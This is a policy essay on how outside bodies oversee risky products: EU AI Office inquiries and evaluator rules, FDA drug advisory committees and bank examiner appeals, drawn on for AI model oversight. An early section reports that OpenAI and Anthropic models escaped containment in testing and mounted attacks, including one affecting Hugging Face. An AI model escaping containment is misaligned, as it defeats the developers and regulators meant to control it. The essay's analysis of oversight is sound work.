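The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, the AI Office asked developers about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

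The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing then became the main subject. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on October 9. It later contributed questions to the requests the AI Office sent the two companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

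Virkkunen's explanation of a further round of questions on November 6 shows how much the Office depends on developers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

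The Commission received replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has used its power to request information, but has not announced a model evaluation, an order or a fine. The panel has influenced the questions, although no qualified alert is publicly known.

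Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during tests, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. KultureGeek points out that developers of systemic-risk models also have to assess risks that arise during development. If the courts side with the companies, the AI Office may have to wait until a model is on sale before it can act on the kind of evidence that METR and Apollo Research are looking for inside developers.

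### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with input from companies and other groups, describes one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta declined in 2025 and has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but it does not expressly require outside evaluators. Virkkunen, however, told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Code requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable. A public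 call open for 20 business days would count as a search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. The developer includes the evaluators' reports in the file it sends to the AI Office, but it still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them. If the AI Office disagrees, it has to use its powers under the Act.

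The Code does not define adequate access precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. It proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, and they get minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they get partial access to its internal workings and substantial information. At the highest, they get full access and comprehensive information.

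Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, an evaluator who could only send prompts to the public version of Larch would learn how often its filters fail. With the filters off, the evaluator would also learn how much Larch could help anyone who found a reliable way past them. Greater access creates security risks and takes up the developer's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think technical protections and safeguards from other industries can probably keep these problems under control.

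Independence is just as hard to define. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed a draft with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office wants evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A strict standard could count against Apollo Research and Goodfire, which OpenAI pays. It might even count against METR, which takes no fees from OpenAI but has used free computing credits from the company. A loose standard would let a developer choose an evaluator that depends on it for future contracts.

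The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibilities inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. These assignments could help the AI Office find out who received a bad report on Larch, which is hard to establish from most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined.

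### Should civil society groups audit AI?

Neither system gives civil society groups, such as digital rights organisations and patients' associations, a regular role in assessing individual products. There is a case for including them, because professional certifiers may not ask the questions that matter most to the people affected.

The stadium cameras' error rate of 0.3% is an average. Suppose that a minority makes up 10% of the crowd and that the cameras wrongly flag 2.1% of its members, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Of the 120 people wrongly stopped, 84 would belong to the minority. A certifier who checked only the average would miss this disparity. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a similar pattern in commercial software that classified faces by gender. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned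 men. They tested the products without inside access, using photographs they had collected themselves.

Civil society groups also depend less on developers for money and future access than most professional evaluators do. If someone had asked PIP's patients what to check, they would probably have said to look inside the implants. With better information, civil society groups could also make fuller use of their existing rights, such as the right of approved consumer organisations to bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the Act that harm consumers.

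One objection is that many of these groups lack the skill to test a frontier model and the security to protect what they would learn. Prompts that get past Larch's filters, for example, would be dangerous if they leaked. This is a good reason not to give every group full access, but it applies less to the stadium cameras, where the most useful evidence is a table of error rates. A civil society group could also hire specialists or work with a university.

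Impartiality is a harder problem. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent and objective. A group that campaigns against all face recognition could hardly assess the cameras impartially, and the company would have strong grounds for appeal if the group refused to certify them. Such groups also choose their own causes and answer to their members and donors, so including them does not give the public as a whole a say. That is one argument for citizens' panels, whose organisers select members by lot.

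Companies might also invite a friendly civil society group, give it little information and cite its participation as approval. The group's reputation would then protect the product, much as Apollo's could protect OpenAI if Apollo's work were too narrow in scope.

These objections are stronger against giving civil society groups the power to certify than against giving them a say in what certifiers examine. The EU could require notified bodies to publish their test plans for comment, report error rates for the groups most likely to suffer, and answer reasoned objections in writing. It could also give affected groups a clear right to appeal against a certificate, as the 2021 proposal seemed to allow. Under the amended Act, public equality and human rights bodies can already obtain documents about high-risk systems from the market surveillance authority when their duties require it. The EU could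 extend some of that access to approved private groups, but few could afford to analyse the documents without funding. If the money came from a levy on the companies, it would have to pass through a public fund to protect the groups' independence.

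## Drug advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. When an application is difficult, the agency can call a public meeting of outside experts, who discuss the evidence and usually vote on it before FDA officials decide. Researchers have compared hundreds of these votes with the FDA's later decisions. The EU's scientific panel has a similar advisory role but no public record of alerts.

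Specialists work on both sides, so what separates them is the committee's independence from the agency and the agency's legal power to decide.

### Who sits on a committee

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. A drug committee usually has five kinds of member.

| Member | Role | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
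| Standing experts | Doctors, statisticians and other scientists, for up to four years | Yes |
| Temporary experts | Specialists whom the FDA picks for one meeting | Yes |
| Consumer representative | Speaks for the general public | Yes |
| Patient representative | Speaks for people with the disease, or their carers | Yes |
| Industry representative | Speaks for drug companies | No |

*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the participants at 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021. Using temporary members lets the FDA match the experts to the drug, but it also gives the agency some control over who judges each application.

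The rules on conflicts of interest do not cover the industry representative, and in April 2025 the FDA said it would remove industry members wherever the law allowed. Other members must disclose their financial interests. For 17 meetings on opioids, the FDA sent 496 invitations, and conflicts kept members out 15 times. GAO found that the agency had still not published its method for judging financial conflicts more than 13 years after Congress told it to.

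Committee members can also have ties to industry through the organisations they belong to. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these ties changed any votes, but it suggests that a civil society seat on an AI panel would need rules covering both the member's own shares and the funding of the member's organisation.

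### What the committee is asked

The FDA writes the questions that committee members vote on. Its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that the questions not be leading and that members discuss the evidence first. Members then all vote at the same time, so that nobody is swayed by how others vote, and an official reads out each member's name and vote. Members can explain their votes afterwards. A chair who wants a vote on another question should first check with FDA officials that it is appropriate.

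Small changes in the wording of a question can affect how hard members find it to vote. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examined 990 explanations that members of the cancer committee gave for their votes. Only 9% described a hard choice. The estimated share was about 4% when the question was whether to approve the drug, 9% when it was whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and 19% when it was whether to keep or withdraw an approved use. One member believed that a drug worked and deserved approval, but hated having to say whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

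Members may also answer a different question from the one the FDA asked. In April 2026, the FDA asked the cancer committee whether switching patients to camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, at the first sign of a particular mutation brought a meaningful benefit. The committee voted 6 to 3 that it did not. In *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, McKenzie quotes Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, as saying that members became fixated on whether patients lived longer, which the trial was not designed to establish. A panel on Larch could similarly give one answer to "Do the filters stop 98% of serious attempts?" and another to "Is Larch safe enough to release?"

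The vote does not bind the agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, has "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter a committee considers. The Commissioner also has wide discretion over whether to consult a committee. If the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting one, federal law requires it to explain why in the approval letter. A good argument for this arrangement is that a committee meets for a day or so, while the agency has months with the full application and has to answer to Congress for the result.

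### How often the FDA follows the vote

Three studies have counted disagreements.

| Study | Period | Sample | FDA disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other products | 22% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 votes on drugs | 12% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 meetings on drugs | 15%, counting ties as disagreements |

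Two studies appear to contradict each other about whether the FDA or its advisory committees are stricter. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA was stricter in 75% of disagreements. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

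The main reason is how long each study waited before counting approvals. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year. Daval and colleagues' one-year figures for new drugs show the same pattern. The FDA had not yet approved 22 of the 149 drugs that committees supported and had approved 8 of the 66 they opposed, so it was stricter than the committees in 22 of 30 disagreements. By November 2022, leaving out votes that a committee had later reversed, only 5 of 147 supported drugs were still unapproved, while 20 of 60 opposed drugs had reached the market. The FDA was then more lenient in 20 of 25 disagreements, which suggests that much of its early strictness was delay. Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019) reports a similar result from the earlier study, in which 29 of the 48 new products that the FDA turned down after a favourable vote later won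 approval.

In safety meetings, by contrast, the FDA often did not follow the committee's vote. This happened in 13 of the 27 that Zhang and colleagues examined, and in 12 of those 13 the agency had not taken a recommended safety step within a year. The FDA also disagreed more often with committees that were divided. Media coverage, public speakers and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference.

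Some of the 88% agreement would happen by chance, because the committees and the FDA both usually favour approval. In the later figures for new drugs, committees supported 71% and the FDA approved 78%. Two bodies deciding independently at those rates would agree about 62% of the time.

### Why the counts do not show who was right

Even agreement well above chance does not prove that the advice was good or that it changed anything. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA, may predict what it would have done anyway, or may sit on a committee that the agency has organised to favour the outcome it wants. The advisers and the agency also read the same FDA analysis before the meeting, so an error in it could mislead both.

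Disagreement between the FDA and its advisers is no easier to interpret. In 2007, a committee voted 5 to 4 against the use of Avastin for advanced breast cancer. The FDA approved it anyway in 2008 because it appeared to slow tumour growth. The advisers look right in hindsight because, as *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recounts, a later trial did not show that the drug helped women live longer, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011.

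The case of selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, supports the opposite conclusion. In 2019, a committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for the results of a further trial, but the FDA approved the drug without waiting. The trial later succeeded, though it tested selinexor in combination with other drugs and in patients at an earlier stage of treatment. That result favored the FDA's decision, but the advisers could still have been right that the evidence in 2019 was too weak to justify approval.

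Many negative votes came years before the FDA approved the drug, and the company may have produced better data in the meantime. In most of these cases, the FDA did not ask the committee again. It did reconvene committees for six new drugs that they had opposed, and all six votes changed to support. The FDA and a committee may also agree on every fact but disagree about how much risk a dying patient should be free to take, and no later trial could settle that disagreement. If both reject a drug that would have worked, their decisions still count as an agreement.

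### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, which Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease and sold as Aduhelm. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. A later analysis with more data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

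In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether, given the other data, the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA's clinical reviewers had been favourable, but its statistical reviewer had not.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure here was the reduction in amyloid. At the meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, so the advisers never voted on the FDA's eventual basis for approval. Three of them resigned. One, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. His view could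 have influenced the study by Daval and colleagues, which he later co-wrote, but its counts come from public records that anyone can check.

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated and, in December 2022, reported a process "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and worked together on the briefing document for the advisers. The FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data.

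In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited the effect of the approval by deciding to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up on the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial that was meant to confirm its benefit, so nobody knows whether it works. Lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, which gives the FDA's reasoning some support but doesn't show that aducanumab works.

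Joseph Daval said in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* that overrides of this kind happened about once a year from 2010 to 2021. Aducanumab stands out because the FDA changed the grounds for its decision after consulting its experts. A regulator that does this could be required to consult them again on the new question.

### Disputing a decision

A company that the FDA turns down has several options.

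1. It can fix the problems that the FDA lists in its refusal letter and apply again. Most companies do this, because it is usually quicker than an appeal.
2. It can appeal to a more senior FDA official, who looks at the same evidence and aims to answer within 30 days. The company can continue up the management chain, and can ask for a committee to consider the dispute.
3. It can request a formal hearing. The FDA may refuse if it sees no genuine dispute about the facts.
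4. After a final refusal, it can go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

The senior official can review a decision almost from scratch, but works for the same agency. The court is independent, but it tends to defer to the agency, and a case can take years to get there. Vanda Pharmaceuticals applied in 2018 to market its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag. The FDA turned it down in 2019 and refused a hearing in 2024, and an appeals court set aside that refusal in August 2025.

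When the FDA wants to withdraw a drug's approval, delay helps the company. In 2020, FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, after a trial found no benefit. The maker contested this at a hearing, where advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

Outsiders have more ways to take part than they do under the FRONTIER Act. Anyone can petition the FDA to change a decision, or ask it to refer a question about a particular prescription drug to a committee under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Utilization of an advisory committee at the request of an interested person* (2011). The referral request must explain why the matter is important, and the FDA can refuse it.

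Challenging the FDA in court is harder. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed abortion could not challenge the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the rules had not injured them. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court held that terminally ill people have no constitutional right to drugs the FDA has not approved.

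The FDA can also send a dispute to a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of scientists that holds a hearing and writes an initial decision with reasons. The agency used one after outsiders objected to its approval of the sweetener aspartame. In 1980, the board recommended keeping aspartame off the market until further studies had addressed a possible link to brain tumours. The FDA Commissioner overruled the board in 1981.

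### Fewer meetings, then a difficult return

Advisory committees can lose influence when an agency consults them less often, even if it still follows most of their advice. The FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The agency continued to follow most of the advice it received.

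The decline resumed in 2025, when the FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds, down from 38 the year before (STAT, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (Allen, 2025, *FDA Leaders Moving to Abandon Advisory Committee Reviews of Specific New Drugs*). The agency also went against 3 of the year's 7 votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies (BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*), though seven votes are too few to establish a trend.

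The FDA also used "expert panels" outside the committee system. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) reports Daval and Kesselheim's argument that these panels may break the federal law on advisory committees.

A public vote by outsiders is not necessarily rigorous. The FDA's drug committees resumed meeting in April 2026 after a nine-month gap, and the agency's leadership had changed by summer. In July, a committee voted 10 to 3 for Replimune's melanoma treatment, which the FDA had rejected twice. The agency's reviewers still called the main trial "not interpretable", and the FDA let its target date for a decision pass without comment, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*. The same month, advisers narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or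 effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026).

On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency had another temporary head. The Commissioner decides how much weight to give the committees' advice, so each change of Commissioner can alter the committees' influence even if the rules stay the same.

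The FDA has also sought advice on AI from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which met in November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). A year later, the committee considered such devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the chair's statement that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools. The committee was advising on a class of products, not on whether to approve a particular one.

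In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate these devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes its central idea, which is to assess a device somewhat as examiners assess a doctor. Tests of knowledge, safety and communication would come first, followed by a trial under realistic clinical conditions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

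### From drugs to AI models

The committees' public record is the easiest practice to copy. If a panel voted by name on a stated question before each major AI release, and the developer or agency published its decision with reasons, outsiders could count how often decision-makers ignored the advice. They cannot do this for the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The panel would need a fixed trigger, such as a model crossing a capability threshold, because the FDA's experience shows the risk of letting the body that receives the advice choose when to ask for it.

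The evidence in an AI audit would be much weaker than it is for drugs. A clinical trial compares treated patients with similar untreated ones, on an outcome the company names in advance. When Capricor presented a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in July 2026, it relied on a revised statistical plan, but FDA reviewers held it to the original plan, under which the trial had failed. The committee voted 9 to 3 against the therapy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns*. AI developers could also register their tests and pass marks in advance. But no trial can measure how often Larch will contribute to a disaster, and attackers will change their methods once they learn what its filters block.

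Drug committees also work with a legal standard that has, since 1962, required a company to provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that its drug works. Officials and advisers argue about how to apply it, but they know the company has to prove its case. Larch would fail its 2% limit under a similar rule. Without one, each member of an AI panel would have to decide who bears the burden of proof, and a split vote might reflect those choices more than any disagreement about Larch.

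Delays and secrecy would also be problems for an AI panel. Among drugs approved after a favourable vote, the median wait was 74 days, and an AI developer might have a newer model ready by then. A committee can discuss most trial results in public, but it would have to examine in private the prompts that defeat Larch's filters. Hospitals cannot opt out of being attacked with Larch the way patients can refuse a drug after discussing its dangers with a doctor, so hospitals would need a seat on the panel even if they never bought the product.

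## Appeals against bank examiners' rulings

Resident bank examiners are government inspectors who work inside the largest American banks all year, unlike FDA advisers, who meet for a day or so. Anthropic cited the examiners as a model when it let METR's staff work inside the company. According to Clubic, Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners there to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar aim for AI, which is to help evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

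Since 1994, federal law has also required bank regulators to hear appeals against their examiners' rulings, but the appeal system has hardly ever changed a decision.

### What examiners can demand of a bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve oversees the other insured state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks.

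Examiners read loan files and internal reports, and can question a bank's officers under oath. They grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on six subjects known as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay depositors who want their money back) and sensitivity to market risk. When they find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which tells the bank to fix it.

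A bad grade can raise a bank's insurance premiums and keep its parent company out of new lines of business even if the agency issues no order, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, a note by a lawyer at Cravath, Swaine & Moore. If the bank does not fix its problems, the agency can issue a binding order, impose fines or remove managers, and in the worst case the authorities close the bank.

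METR has no such powers over Anthropic, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Anthropic also gives METR access voluntarily, whereas a bank must have a regulator, though it can sometimes switch regulators by changing its charter.

METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, whereas bank examiners may not publish theirs. Examination reports and ratings are confidential, and regulations forbid a bank to reveal even its own good rating. The public does see formal enforcement orders and, after a costly failure, an official review. Examiners can get results in private because the bank knows that an enforcement order could follow. An AI evaluator that kept its findings equally secret would have very little influence without similar powers.

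### One disputed rating

Suppose examiners lower Alder Bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 because they think it has set aside too little money for bad property loans. Alder thinks the examiners misread the files.

At any of the three agencies, Alder would first talk to the examiners, preferably before the rating is final, and then to their managers. The OCC also allows an informal appeal to the local supervisory office within 10 days. Each agency has an ombudsman who can help the two sides reach an agreement. If they can't agree, the formal appeal process depends on the agency.

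| Regulator and stage | Who reviews the rating | Standard of review | Alder's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC, first | The director of the division that issued it | Fresh | 60 days |
| FDIC, final | Three officials from outside the FDIC's current staff | Fresh, within FDIC policy | 30 days |
| OCC, first (optional) | A deputy comptroller who took no part in the ruling | Not stated | 60 days |
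| OCC, final | The ombudsman, who reports to the head of the agency | Not stated | 60 days, or 15 after a deputy comptroller's decision |
| Federal Reserve, first | Staff from other regional Reserve Banks | Fresh | 30 days |
| Federal Reserve, final | Senior staff who took no part in the ruling | Deferential | 14 days |

The lower rating normally stays in force during the appeal. At the FDIC, Alder can ask the division director to suspend it, and the director must weigh the harm of suspending the rating against the harm of keeping it. Suspension might leave a real danger unaddressed, but if the rating is wrong, Alder might lose money or customers while it stays in force.

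Until 2026, a committee of FDIC board members and senior officials heard appeals at the agency's final stage. In January 2021, the FDIC created an independent office to replace the committee, but it abolished the office in May 2022 before the office had considered any appeals. The agency revived the idea in July 2025 and adopted the current rules, *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, in January 2026. The new Office of Supervisory Appeals opened on August 4, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026).

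Each panel must include someone with experience of supervising or examining banks and someone who has worked in the industry. Current employees of the FDIC or of insured banks cannot serve. The office began with three reviewing officials, just enough for one panel. If one of them has a conflict of interest, the FDIC's chairperson can appoint a temporary replacement or let the other two decide. This gives the head of the agency some influence over who hears a case.

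Several rules limit what the panel can do for Alder, even though it reviews the rating afresh:

- Alder has to prove that the rating was wrong.
- The panel considers only the facts as they stood when the examiners ruled. If Alder has since set aside more money, that does not count.
- The panel cannot change FDIC policy, and the agency's lawyers can make it revise a decision that they think conflicts with policy.
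- Alder may lose access to the panel if the FDIC gives notice of a formal enforcement action over unsafe practices or money laundering. It would then have to contest the facts in the slower enforcement process.

Even if Alder files each appeal immediately, the FDIC can take 180 days under its deadlines: 45 for the director, 90 for the panel to meet and 45 for the panel to decide.

The OCC proposed a similar change in February. *Bank Appeals Process* (2026) would adopt fresh review and have an Appeals Board decide appeals instead of the ombudsman. The board would consist of the chief national bank examiner and two people appointed for fixed terms. Until the OCC adopts a final rule, its 2013 guidance applies.

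Alder might also go to court. Open Banker's *Litigating Supervisory Ratings* describes *Builders Bank v. FDIC*, in which a federal appeals court held that a bank has a concrete stake in its rating because the rating affects its insurance premiums. That stake allows a bank to sue, but judges may still decline to second-guess the examiners on whether its managers are competent.

### How often banks appeal and win

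The standard study of these appeals is *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, by law professor Julie Andersen Hill (2015). It covers the appeals processes at the federal banking agencies and the regulator of credit unions (customer-owned banks). Hill found these processes "sometimes dysfunctional and seldom used".

Credit unions seldom took disputes over examiners' rulings to their regulator's regional offices. They did so 140 times from 2002 to 2012, according to Credit Union Watch's *Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* (2014), which describes a draft of Hill's study. That is about 13 times a year in an industry of roughly 7,000 to 10,000 institutions. Ratings were the most common subject.

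More recent figures from the OCC are similar.

| Type of appeal | Period | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All appeals to the ombudsman | 2024 | 11, from 1,040 institutions | Examiners won 10; one split decision |
| Referrals of suspected lending discrimination to other departments | 2017–2024 | 12 | Examiners won all 12 |
| Ratings of large loans that several banks share, first appeal | 2021–2024 | 30 | Examiners won about 80% |

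These numbers are small. Even if banks had a 20% chance of winning a discrimination appeal, they would lose 12 in a row about 7% of the time. Still, the numbers together suggest that a bank's chances are poor.

Some banks win their appeals. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Board overruled the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond and let a bank count $8.4 million from a share sale as capital. In 2023, the FDIC withdrew a finding that a bank had broken insider-lending rules by lending to its chairman. CLS Blue Sky Blog presents both as successes, but its footnote for the first cites an official review of the failure of that bank, Waccamaw, which closed within months of winning. As with the FDA's disagreements with its advisers, the later outcome does not settle who was right at the time. The reversal may still have been correct, since the question was whether the money from the share sale counted as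 capital, not whether the bank was healthy.

### Accurate rulings, fear or futility

Banks may rarely win appeals because examiners are usually right, or because examiners correct their mistakes before anyone files an appeal. The OCC accepts that informal talks may resolve most disputes. But a low success rate is weak evidence of accuracy when the reviewers may be deferring to the examiners. The rate also depends on which banks appeal. If banks appealed only when they had a strong case, they should win fairly often. Davis Polk's *Supervisory appeals OCC proposed rule vs FDIC guidelines* points out that the banks most likely to appeal are often those facing enforcement action, and these may appeal even with a weak case because they have little left to lose.

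Banks and their lawyers more often give fear of retaliation as the explanation. Examiners have wide discretion over where to look and what to criticise, and they will examine the bank again next year. The agencies prohibit retaliation. The OCC's ombudsman contacts a bank 60 days after the decision on its appeal, and again 60 days after its next examination, to ask whether it has faced retaliation. If it has, the ombudsman can recommend that the next examination exclude the staff whose ruling the bank contested.

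Evidence that banks fear retaliation is much stronger than evidence that it happens. CLS Blue Sky Blog says most examiners will try to be impartial. It also recommends that banks hire outside lawyers to make the difficult arguments, advice that benefits law firms.

The low chance of success has the best support in the figures, but it and fear of the examiner reinforce each other. Suppose the lower rating costs Alder $2 million, an appeal costs $150,000 and the chance of winning is 10%. The appeal is worth $200,000 on average, so Alder should file. If Alder also sees a 3% chance that an annoyed examiner will cost it another $2 million, that adds an expected loss of $60,000. The total expected cost is then $210,000, which is more than the appeal is worth. With a 30% chance of winning, Alder would appeal despite the same fear.

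The number of appeals does not show how accurate examiners are. A regulator could learn more by having a second team re-examine a random sample of banks that did not appeal. Mondaq reports that the OCC expects its proposed rules to bring more appeals. If banks then appeal far more often and still lose under fresh review, there will be stronger evidence that examiners' rulings are accurate.

The FDIC has adopted much, but not all, of what Hill recommended. Hill wanted banks to be able to appeal directly to a body outside the examination function, but Alder must first go to the examiners' own boss. She also wanted a broad range of appealable matters, a clear and rigorous standard of review, and detailed publication of every decision. The FDIC now has a clear standard and publishes decisions with the bank's name removed, which later appellants can cite as precedent. But it excludes many enforcement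 cases from appeal, so the range of appealable matters is narrower than she wanted.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Appeals deal with examiners who are too harsh or wrong. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, failed in 2023 because neither the bank nor its examiners acted quickly enough, even though the examiners had found many of its problems.

The bank had grown fast on deposits from technology companies and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank.

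| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on how the bank manages liquidity |
| May 2022 | They issue three more, on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | They lower its management rating and judge its governance deficient, which restricts its expansion |
| November 2022 | They issue a formal finding on how it manages interest rate risk |
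| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdraw $42 billion in a day |
| March 10, 2023 | The authorities close the bank, with 31 findings still open |

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure. It found that examiners had not grasped how serious the weaknesses were and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. They rated its liquidity satisfactory despite the six findings. Staff spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make the bank improve, and had not finished when the bank collapsed. The review partly blamed pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

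Stronger appeals may make examiners slower to issue findings, since an examiner who expects to defend every finding before an independent panel may wait until the case has no weaknesses. Keeping rulings in force during an appeal reduces the delay after a finding, but it does not stop examiners from hesitating before they issue one.

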